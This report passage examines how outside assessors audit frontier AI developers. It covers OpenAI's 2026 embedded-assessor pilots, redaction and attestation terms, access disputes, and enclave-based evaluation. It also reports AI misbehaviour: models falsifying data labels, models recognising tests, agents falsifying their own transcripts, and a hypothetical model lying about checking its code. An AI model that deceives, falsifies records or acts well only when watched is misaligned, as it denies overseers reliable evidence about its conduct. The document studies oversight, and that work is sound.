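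METR's terms let the developer choose what to remove and let the evaluator say how much it mattered. That stops a developer from removing important evidence unnoticed, but nobody independent decides whether a redaction is justified. A judge could do that in the court cases. Without a judge, a developer could let a second evaluator, under the same NDA, read the redacted evidence and publish its own estimate. Two independent estimates near two would be more convincing than one, particularly as METR found the evidence ambiguous. The developer would have to share its secrets with a few more people, but not with the public.

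## OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Staff from all four organisations would work inside OpenAI as "embedded assessors". METR had described the terms of its earlier 2026 reviews when it published the results. Transluce and Apollo described the terms of their new agreements in advance, so readers can judge those terms before they know the findings.

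Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's outlines of the projects. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions ("subversion") and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second project to test the monitors. Goodfire will analyse models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task.

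OpenAI says these projects complement its safety cases. As Constantin explains, a safety case is a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of some activity, made up of specific claims that evidence can test. Apollo will examine four such claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims are easier to refute than a general statement that the models are safe, because a single log of an attempt inside OpenAI would disprove the third.

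### Why the assessors wanted to work inside OpenAI

Before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version and could read the model's chain of thought on only two of them. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra remarked in 41–51% of samples that it might be in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment with its developers' intentions.

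Records of training and everyday use inside the company might solve this problem where a longer test of the same kind would not, because they show what a model did when Apollo wasn't testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) added that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model, and an auditor can't learn that by questioning the model.

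The new agreement gives Apollo four months and a team of six, or 24 person-months if all six work full time. This large increase from three days may explain why Apollo accepted terms it considered too weak.

### What each assessor agreed to

The table draws on Transluce's announcement, Apollo's summary of its terms and OpenAI's outlines of the projects. A dash means that these sources do not give the term for that assessor. OpenAI's general protocols for the pilots may cover some of the missing terms. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through its training.

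| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models subvert their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; a test of monitors, agreed provisionally | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months, with six staff | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
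| Payment | — | — | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Staff approval | — | — | OpenAI approves each person | — |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Model internals |
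| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
| Publication | Two public reports; limits on using employees' remarks | — | A public report on released models only | Some findings as the work proceeds |
| Appeals | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee | — |

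METR's column has many dashes because the terms of its earlier agreement with OpenAI, which METR described in detail, may not apply to the new work. Likewise, Transluce's refusal of payment does not show whether Goodfire also refused it, and OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment to every assessor.

The stated purpose of OpenAI's approval of Transluce's staff is to screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is narrower than a right to reject anyone for any reason, but Transluce does not say whether OpenAI must explain a rejection.

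Access will also change during the work. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing this gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests.

### Removing the evidence but keeping the finding

Apollo's redaction clause treats a finding differently from the evidence for it. If Apollo concluded that one set of programming exercises had taught a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the exercises, their number and the formula used to reward the model, but not to delete the conclusion simply because customers would dislike it.

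The word "simply" weakens the clause, because a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential, and a developer that wanted to hide it would naturally cite confidentiality. The clause stops an openly self-serving request, but someone would have to judge OpenAI's motives to stop one that used confidentiality as a pretext.

Apollo has some protection against disguised requests because it may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. If OpenAI removed the reward formula, for example, Apollo would be as confident as before because it had seen the formula, but readers could no longer check its reasoning. Apollo could truthfully say that the redactions "did not change our conclusions" even though readers would have much less evidence than Apollo had.

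Transluce's announcement omits the sentence about unfavourable findings, but says that Transluce has editorial control and the right to disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The category of information that OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove is also broad, since almost anything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public until published.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposed a tighter rule on redaction in September. Redactions would have a time limit and could protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit would matter because many secrets lose their value within a year or two. Transluce's terms set no date on which it could publish what OpenAI had removed.

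### Turning a conversation into publishable evidence

Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation is a statement that the company itself stands behind. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

This rule is reasonable because an employee may misremember, exaggerate or describe a plan that the company later dropped, and quoting the remark in a report would make it look like an established fact. An attestation also makes the company responsible for the claim. If OpenAI confirmed in writing that a monitor had covered a whole training run and this was false, it could not blame the error on one engineer's poor memory.

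The rule is much less helpful when the remark embarrasses the company itself. An employee's private account is often valuable because it differs from the official one. Asking OpenAI to confirm the account also reveals that somebody gave it, and in a small team the company may easily guess who. Employees who understand this may say less. Apollo can leave the employee out if it can find the same information in records, but it needs access to the right ones.

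NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

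### Results that only the board committee will see

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which OpenAI uses itself but has not released. OpenAI has an understandable commercial interest in this rule, because such results could reveal what it plans to sell next and how capable that product will be. The results might also be misleading if OpenAI fixed the problems they described before release.

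A model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it, as in the Hugging Face incident, where an internal research model ran most of the agents. If Transluce's rule had applied to METR's investigation, METR would have had to leave out most of what it found. The rule in the November pilot is stricter in this respect than the one OpenAI accepted in August, though METR was investigating a known incident that had harmed another company, while Transluce is reviewing tests.

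The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's staff and executives do not resolve them.

Access to the full report gives the committee, which has authority over the company, information that managers might prefer to withhold. It may also make managers more careful about redactions, since the committee can compare the public report with the full one. Still, the committee belongs to the organisation under examination, and customers have no way to find out what it read. Transluce describes it as an independent oversight committee, but does not say that it must act on a report, rule on a dispute by a deadline or publish its reasons.

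### Conflicts of interest and cool-off periods

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A conflict disclosure reveals an interest that could bias an assessor, such as shares in a rival or a job application to the developer. A cool-off period is a time after an assignment when a person may not take certain other work.

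Cool-off periods can stop an assessor from taking OpenAI's secrets straight to a rival, and they can discourage an assessor who hopes to work for OpenAI from going easy on it. To prevent the second problem in financial auditing, US law generally bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

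A cool-off period, like the proposed limits on working for two developers at once, would burden a small nonprofit far more if it applied to the whole organisation than if it applied to individuals. A short period might provide much of the protection of a longer one, because details of training methods go out of date quickly.

Goodfire's dealings with OpenAI show why conflict disclosures are useful. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI's interest may also give Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with it.

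Goodfire's assignment differs from the others too, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, the work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an audit done on the public's behalf.

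### Three imagined findings

For example, suppose Transluce discovers that a released model falsely reports having checked its code in 5% of long programming tasks, and that OpenAI's own test misses almost all of these false reports.

Transluce writes this up and sends OpenAI the draft. OpenAI asks it to remove the internal test's questions, which are intellectual property, and Transluce agrees. The public learns that the model lies in this way and that OpenAI's test misses it. Other researchers can then look for the same behaviour in the public product, so they don't have to rely entirely on Transluce. The board committee also receives the questions. If the finding also described a way to exploit the model, publication might be delayed, because OpenAI's protocols provide for responsible disclosure periods, which give a developer time to fix a flaw before others learn of it.

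Suppose Transluce finds the same lie in an internal-only model, where it occurs in 30% of tasks. The OpenAI staff who receive the draft and the board committee would learn about it, but the public would not, nor would other developers who might be making the same mistake in training. Readers of Transluce's announcement would know that it examined at least one internal-only model, but not whether the results were good or bad. The announcement does not make clear whether Transluce could publish the result if OpenAI released the model a month later.

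Apollo would not necessarily have to keep the same discovery secret. It has access to unreleased models, and one of its two public reports will cover OpenAI's internal use of models. The terms Apollo has described let OpenAI request redactions but do not include a blanket ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Apollo might therefore be able to publish the conclusion without the confidential details. METR's rights would depend on its own agreement.

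The last finding comes from a conversation in which an OpenAI engineer whom the company has approved tells an Apollo researcher that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend during training. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word, so it asks for the monitor's logs. If the logs show a gap, Apollo has established the fact independently and can include it, subject to redaction. If OpenAI doesn't provide the logs, Apollo can ask for an attestation.

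If OpenAI also refused to provide an attestation, readers would learn of Apollo's request, the refusal, and how it limited the conclusions. They might not learn that the request concerned a monitor. Apollo's team and the OpenAI staff who handled the request would know the full details. The board committee might not, because the promise to send it a complete report is in Transluce's terms and does not automatically apply to Apollo.

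An engineer whom OpenAI had not approved might never report a colleague's mistake. Apollo would have to contact OpenAI before hearing the details, and few people would want to come forward under those conditions.

### Whether OpenAI has a veto

Under the excerpts from its 2025 contract, OpenAI could veto entire publications, because assessors needed its written approval before publishing anything. Neither Transluce nor Apollo describes such a power in the new agreements. Transluce has editorial control, and Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. It is therefore inaccurate to say that OpenAI generally has a veto over the reports.

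The word "veto" fits some of the individual terms much better. OpenAI can reject a member of Transluce's staff or a request for more access. It can also block a remark that Apollo can't confirm elsewhere by withholding an attestation. OpenAI doesn't need a veto over Transluce's results about internal-only models, because the agreement already forbids their publication.

Redactions are harder to classify. Both assessors write that OpenAI can "request" them, which suggests the assessor can refuse. But Transluce also refers to OpenAI's "restrictions" and has an appeals procedure, which it would not need if it could ignore a request. Every stage of the appeal is within OpenAI or its controlling nonprofit. A request upheld on appeal probably works as a veto over that evidence, unless the assessor is willing to risk a breach of contract.

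### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise when doing so.

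Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. Nobody had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for messaging. Von Arx compared the assessors to an employee who could discuss the company's business only with approved colleagues and couldn't read its internal messages.

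The omission of Slack matters because an auditor needs to know what to ask for. In August, METR had to compare its first set of transcripts with the agents' message board to discover that the set was incomplete. Internal messages could reveal similar gaps. An assessor given only a prepared folder might never hear of a strange result that engineers had spent a week discussing, and so would not know to request the data.

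OpenAI has reasons not to give assessors access to everything. Company messages contain personal matters, customers' data and secrets unrelated to safety, and ordinary employees can't read all of them either. The open letter calls for the access that senior employees have when they carry out comparable risk assessments, but it addresses part of this problem by making exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce announced a pilot with much less access. This looks more like a small organisation accepting the access it could get than like inconsistency.

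OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That may be true of the material Apollo and METR will see, but the access could still fall well short of what Altman promised.

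The industry had no settled practice for outside assessments, but OpenAI had detailed proposals to work from. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce's agreement includes an escalation procedure. But a six-week visit isn't continuous, and a developer can change its training or monitors once the assessors leave.

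Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's commitment. That judgment seems fair. A company can reasonably begin with a limited trial, but it should describe the trial as limited, as Transluce did.

### Apollo's complaint in December

Before the pilot, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims, and the November project follows that design.

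EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the scope of the work. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI thought the job extended only to "one part of one model's training". Even before this dispute, Apollo had described the terms as below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

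EconoTimes reports both Meinke's complaint and OpenAI's description of the pilot. OpenAI said that Apollo would have access to models, training records and monitoring information, along with staff support and computing resources. This does not directly answer Meinke, because a developer could provide all of this for a single part of one model's training. Both descriptions could therefore be accurate.

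The original outline was vague enough to allow the disagreement. Under it, Apollo would get "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data for the first stage of the work, but it didn't specify how many models or how much of their training this covered. OpenAI may have thought the two sides had agreed on a small selection, while Apollo expected a broader one. Outsiders would need to see the contract to decide who was right.

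The narrower scope would seriously weaken the results. A developer usually trains a model in several stages, and a reward that encourages deception in one stage may be absent from the next. If Apollo examined only one stage and found nothing, it could not support the claim that training did not encourage subversion, though one clear case would refute that claim. Researchers at Nightingale similarly warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

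### AEF-1 and the value of disclosing limits

Apollo could make this complaint in public because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce plans to document its own conditions with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The Forum's letter lists METR's report on four AI companies and SecureBio's published principles among the early uses of the standard.

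A common standard is useful because auditors otherwise choose which limits to mention. One might describe every redaction but forget to say that the developer had approved the auditor's staff. If auditors report against the same conditions, readers can notice what is missing and compare audits. A developer would also find it harder to present a restriction as normal if several competitors had managed without it. The letter treats AEF-1 as one example of such terms and says that embedded evaluation needs far more work.

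Disclosing an audit's limits can correct a reader's impression of it. Suppose a model goes through ten stages of training, and an assessor who saw only one of them finds no problem. A report that omitted this limit would seem to clear the whole model. If the report disclosed it, a careful reader would know that the other nine stages were unexamined, but would have no more evidence about them. A model that learned to deceive in one of those stages would be just as dangerous with the disclosure as without it.

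An assessor also can't disclose a limit it hasn't noticed. METR learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, so even an honest report after the first visit would have omitted this. More access is the main remedy for this kind of gap, but AEF-1 cannot compel a developer to grant it.

Disclosure can still put pressure on a developer during an audit, as METR's draft reports seem to have done in August. Apollo's complaint became public less than three weeks after the pilot's announcement, so OpenAI has time to widen the scope before Apollo finishes its reports.

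## Secure rooms, research interfaces and enclaves that limit leaks by technical means

The more access a developer gives an auditor, the more the auditor can leak. An NDA lets the developer sue after a leak, but a rival that has learned a training method will still know it. The developer also has to discover the leak first, and Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *NDAI* that enforcing secrecy after disclosure would in principle mean monitoring every possible use of the information.

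### When a contract deters a leak

An NDA can still prevent a leak by making it too costly. Suppose an auditor treats a breach purely as a business decision. The contract deters the breach if

p × (min(D, A) + R) > G

Here p is the chance that the developer detects the breach and proves it, D is the damages a court would award, and A is the amount the auditor can pay. R is the future business the auditor would lose, and G is its gain from the breach. The formula takes the smaller of D and A because a court can't collect money that the auditor doesn't have.

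Suppose p is 0.5, D is $50 million, A is $2 million and G is $5 million. If the auditor has no future business to lose, its expected loss is 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million, which is less than G, so the breach is profitable. Raising the damages to $500 million would not change this. If the auditor would also lose $12 million of future business, its expected loss is 0.5 × $14 million, or $7 million, which is more than G, so the breach is no longer profitable.

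Most of the deterrence for a small audit organisation therefore comes from its hope of further work. That hope also gives the developer influence, because the developer can withdraw work after an unwelcome report as easily as after a leak. An auditor with six clients worth $2 million each might lose all $12 million by leaking, since no developer would trust it again, but only $2 million by offending one client. An auditor that earns all $12 million from one developer would lose it all either way. Unpaid auditors such as METR risk losing future access rather than fees.

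Deterrence is weakest for very valuable secrets and for leaks that are hard to trace. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. If a stolen copy of the weights were worth $50 million to the auditor in the example, the auditor would need more than $98 million of future business at stake for the expected loss to exceed the gain. A hint to a friend at a rival company is worth much less, but the developer might have only a 5% chance of proving the leak. The auditor's expected loss would then be $700,000, even with $12 million of business at stake.

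Many leaks also happen without anyone deciding to break an agreement. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outsiders examine models, including accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that persists. A heavy penalty may make an auditor more careful, but it doesn't stop a thief who has the auditor's password. The report, which Google supported, recommends technical and procedural safeguards alongside contracts.

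### Whether auditors leak more than employees

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer could reduce the risk from auditors to about the level it accepts from its own staff. Employees sign NDAs too, and a developer could apply similar safeguards to auditors who work on its premises. Financial auditors are already formally trained to handle confidential information, agree to terms tailored to each client, and face action from regulators if they use a client's figures for personal gain.

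Employees may even pose the greater risk, according to Casper and colleagues, because developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers. Even without copying a file, a researcher who changes jobs takes years of knowledge about which experiments worked or failed.

The comparison is plausible, since an auditor usually sees less of the company, and for a much shorter time. But an auditor may see the secrets of several competitors in one year, which an employee rarely does. Casper and colleagues also doubt that, without help from the law, developers could give auditors as strong a reason to follow the rules as employees have. They give no count of leaks by either group, and three of them worked for Apollo Research, which benefits from wider access for auditors.

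### A supervised room

The simplest technical safeguard is a room on the developer's premises. The developer first vets the auditors, then gives them computers that can reach the model but not the internet. The auditors load their tests, examine the weights and the model's internal activity, and can ask engineers questions. Devices and working files stay in the room, and the developer checks whatever the auditors want to take out. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries.

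A secure room is effective against bulk copying, because nobody can memorise billions of weights and an auditor without a storage device or a network connection has no easy way to take them out. It does little to protect a secret short enough to remember, such as which kind of training task made a model better at programming.

A secure room suits a short, intensive investigation in which auditors choose each question based on what they have just found. It hinders audits that last for months or need a specialist who lives abroad. METR's investigators could not recheck OpenAI's transcripts after they went home to finish their report. A secure room also offers little protection to an auditor with secret test questions, because the developer owns the computers and could record the questions.

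### A research interface

With a research interface, the auditor sends instructions from its own office to the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor first receives a mock model and mock data, which it can examine freely while it writes and corrects its test. It then submits the test, the developer's servers run it on the real model, and the auditor receives the result. An auditor could run the classifier test for sycophancy this way without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

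The interface prevents direct copying, but its answers can reveal the weights indirectly. If one unit in the model has an activity of 3 and the interface reports that it contributes 6 to the next unit, the weight between them must be 2. An auditor that could request enough of these values could reconstruct much of the model. The developer therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for adjudicating its objections.

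OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this kind of research, tried a simple version in 2023 with the French video platform Dailymotion. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the pilot. Dailymotion put data about its videos, including how strongly its algorithm recommended each one, on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to practise on. The researchers wrote code to test whether the algorithm favoured highly suggestive videos, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify those videos. The researchers never saw the real data, which spared both sides an extensive legal review.

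This was a real finding about a working product, but Dailymotion had approved the question. Beers and Toner note that in all of OpenMined's deployments up to then, the system's owner could refuse any question. A company with something to hide could choose to approve only the tests it expected to pass.

A research interface works best for auditors who know what they want to measure. It hinders exploration, particularly if a developer's employee has to approve every new piece of code. An investigator in a secure room can read one strange transcript and immediately open the next, whereas each step through an interface might require a separate request.

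### A secure enclave

Secure rooms and ordinary interfaces protect the developer's secrets better than the auditor's. Epoch AI had this problem when it tested a model on private FrontierMath problems by typing them into OpenAI's website. A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is a protected area of a computer where the chips encrypt everything in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it.

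*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two organisations can use an enclave without trusting each other. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to produce signatures that nobody else can forge. When the enclave starts, it computes and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the auditor each check that the fingerprint matches software they trust, a step called attestation. If anyone has altered the software, the fingerprint won't match, and neither side sends anything.

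If it matches, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the auditor sends its encrypted test questions. Each side reviews the code the other wants to run, and the enclave runs it only after both approve. It then sends the results to whichever side the two agreed on and shuts down.

The code may contain secrets, so the method lets each side black out parts of it. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none that could send data out. The auditor can't read the developer's hidden code but has good reason to believe it won't copy the questions.

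OpenMined first tested the approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 71 seconds to move the data and run the test. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

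The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026 and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, brought held-back questions from a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which were designed to elicit harmful answers on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. Neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

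The pilot showed that the procedure could work for a commercial model. The technical report gives no safety score, so it is not evidence that Gemini is safe. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had previously relied on contracts and on not logging test questions. The enclave added to these safeguards but still required the paperwork. Trask, Messing and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

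The protection also had gaps. Some of Google's proprietary code ran without inspection because Google could not easily rewrite all of it in a form that the others could check, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. More importantly, an enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google both owned the model and provided the cloud, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust the company it was testing more than the method ideally requires. This matters little if the concern is that questions might enter training data by accident, but it matters more if someone suspects deliberate cheating. Using another company's cloud would help, as in the 2024 trial, which ran on Microsoft's.

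An enclave stops the auditor from copying the model's weights and the developer from copying the auditor's test. It is poorly suited to interviewing engineers or searching years of company records. It also doesn't show that the model inside is the one the public uses, unless the auditor has some way to compare them. The Gemini pilot needed only one graphics processor, but the largest models run on many. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could leak secrets.

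Enclaves can allow auditors to do more than ask a model questions and read its answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, describes a design from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors record a model's internal activity and steer it, while controls restrict what data leaves the enclave. An auditor would get much of what an ordinary research interface offers and could better check what happens to its own tests.

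### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers and auditors usually argue about how much of a model the auditor may see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether more data or computing power could sometimes substitute for access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much access each probe had to the audited model, how many queries it was given and how large it was. Where two combinations gave equally accurate results, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

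The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs needs little else.

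In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender, for example, might report the decision for a similar applicant whom its model had approved. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final decision stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Probes with access to the model's internals did better because a false answer is harder to disguise there.

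The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, scored on the same scale. Without the models' internal activity, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. Probes given activity from one internal layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers improved scores very little on average, though it helped with one of the four models.

That result could make negotiations easier, because the probes needed only an average of the layer's activity over the reply, compressed to 256 numbers. A developer might agree to release a summary like this through an interface even if it would never release the weights. However, the probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Even with the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so a good score on one kind of lie doesn't prove that an auditor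 has enough access.

Goyal and colleagues studied only three tasks, and the first two used small models they had built themselves. Their experiments also left out documents, logs and interviews, although they say the method could include them. More queries to a model would probably not have revealed that pymetrics' servers did not repeat the bias test, or that OpenAI's agents had falsified their transcripts.

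### Hardware that acts as an NDA

None of these safeguards can erase what a human auditor remembers. Stephenson and colleagues propose replacing the human with an AI agent inside an enclave, which they describe as an "ironclad NDA". They wrote about inventors dealing with investors, who won't pay for an invention without examining it but could then copy it without paying.

In this model, the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into the enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, the investor's agent judges its value, and the two bargain over a price. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything, including whatever the investor's agent learned.

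Suppose an invention would be worth $10 million with the investor's help, and the inventor could earn $4 million alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and earns the $4 million, while the investor earns nothing. With the enclave, they split the additional $6 million equally, so the inventor gets $7 million and the investor $3 million.

This assumes that both sides choose to take part and that their agents follow instructions reasonably well. The model allows for some mistakes by the agents because the investor sets a maximum price and the inventor's agent can reject a low offer. It also assumes that the hardware is secure, at least for secrets below a certain value. That value depends on how many hardware providers would have to collude, how likely they are to be caught and how large a penalty they would face. Deterrence therefore still protects the secret in part, but the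 penalties would fall on hardware companies, which may be able to pay far more than a small auditor.

In an audit version, an AI auditor might read a developer's training records inside an enclave and release a short verdict, after which its memory would be deleted. The developer would not have to worry that the auditor might later tell a rival what it had read. But unlike an investor who declines a deal, an auditor has to convince other people, and nobody could question the AI afterwards or re-examine its evidence. When the AI model that METR used at OpenAI made mistakes, human investigators could check its work against the transcripts. They could not have done so if an enclave had deleted the transcripts.

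Even a short verdict can reveal a secret. Stephenson and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, where merely confirming a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. A verdict that one training method had doubled a company's research speed could similarly help its competitors, even if the enclave protected every other detail.

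## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 and dismissals of 2026

An enclave can protect a developer's files, but an auditor also needs explanations that only the developer's employees can give. During METR's August investigation, an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. An auditor with only the files might not have known to look for that.

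Employees also sign confidentiality agreements, and critics have twice accused OpenAI of punishing or threatening people who might speak about safety. The first accusation, in 2024, concerned the exit agreements it gave departing staff, and the second, in 2026, concerned its dismissal of three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact.

### What departing employees had to sign

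In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements contained lifelong confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, even if the criticism reveals no secret. The agreement also forbade former employees to mention that it existed, so they could not explain their silence.

OpenAI enforced this with equity. It paid its staff partly in a kind of share that they earned, or "vested", in stages. Employees normally expect to keep vested shares after leaving, but under OpenAI's documents, people who refused to sign could lose all of theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused. By his account, his equity was worth about $1.7 million.

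Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Days later, Vox published company documents signed by him that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Vox also reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign their exit agreements, and had warned that it could exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged. Because OpenAI was a private company, anyone excluded would have had great difficulty selling their shares.

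Altman's point that OpenAI never cancelled any equity is a weak defence, since OpenAI would have had no need to carry out the threat if everyone complied. The threat was also unusually strong, because OpenAI already controlled its employees' equity and could have cancelled it without first winning a lawsuit.

Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. The confidentiality obligations stayed in force.

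### Keeping a secret and keeping quiet

OpenAI combined two promises in one document: not to disparage the company and not to disclose its confidential information. A former employee could break either promise without breaking the other. Writing that OpenAI is careless about safety and that its managers put product launches first would disparage the company, but need not reveal anything a competitor could use. A former employee who praised the company on a podcast but described how it trains its next model would not break the non-disparagement promise, even though the description could be worth millions to a rival.

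A developer can justify the confidentiality promise the same way it justifies an auditor's NDA, but that argument doesn't extend to non-disparagement. A company may reasonably want protection from lies, but defamation law already provides some. The non-disparagement clause adds protection from criticism that is true or is honest opinion.

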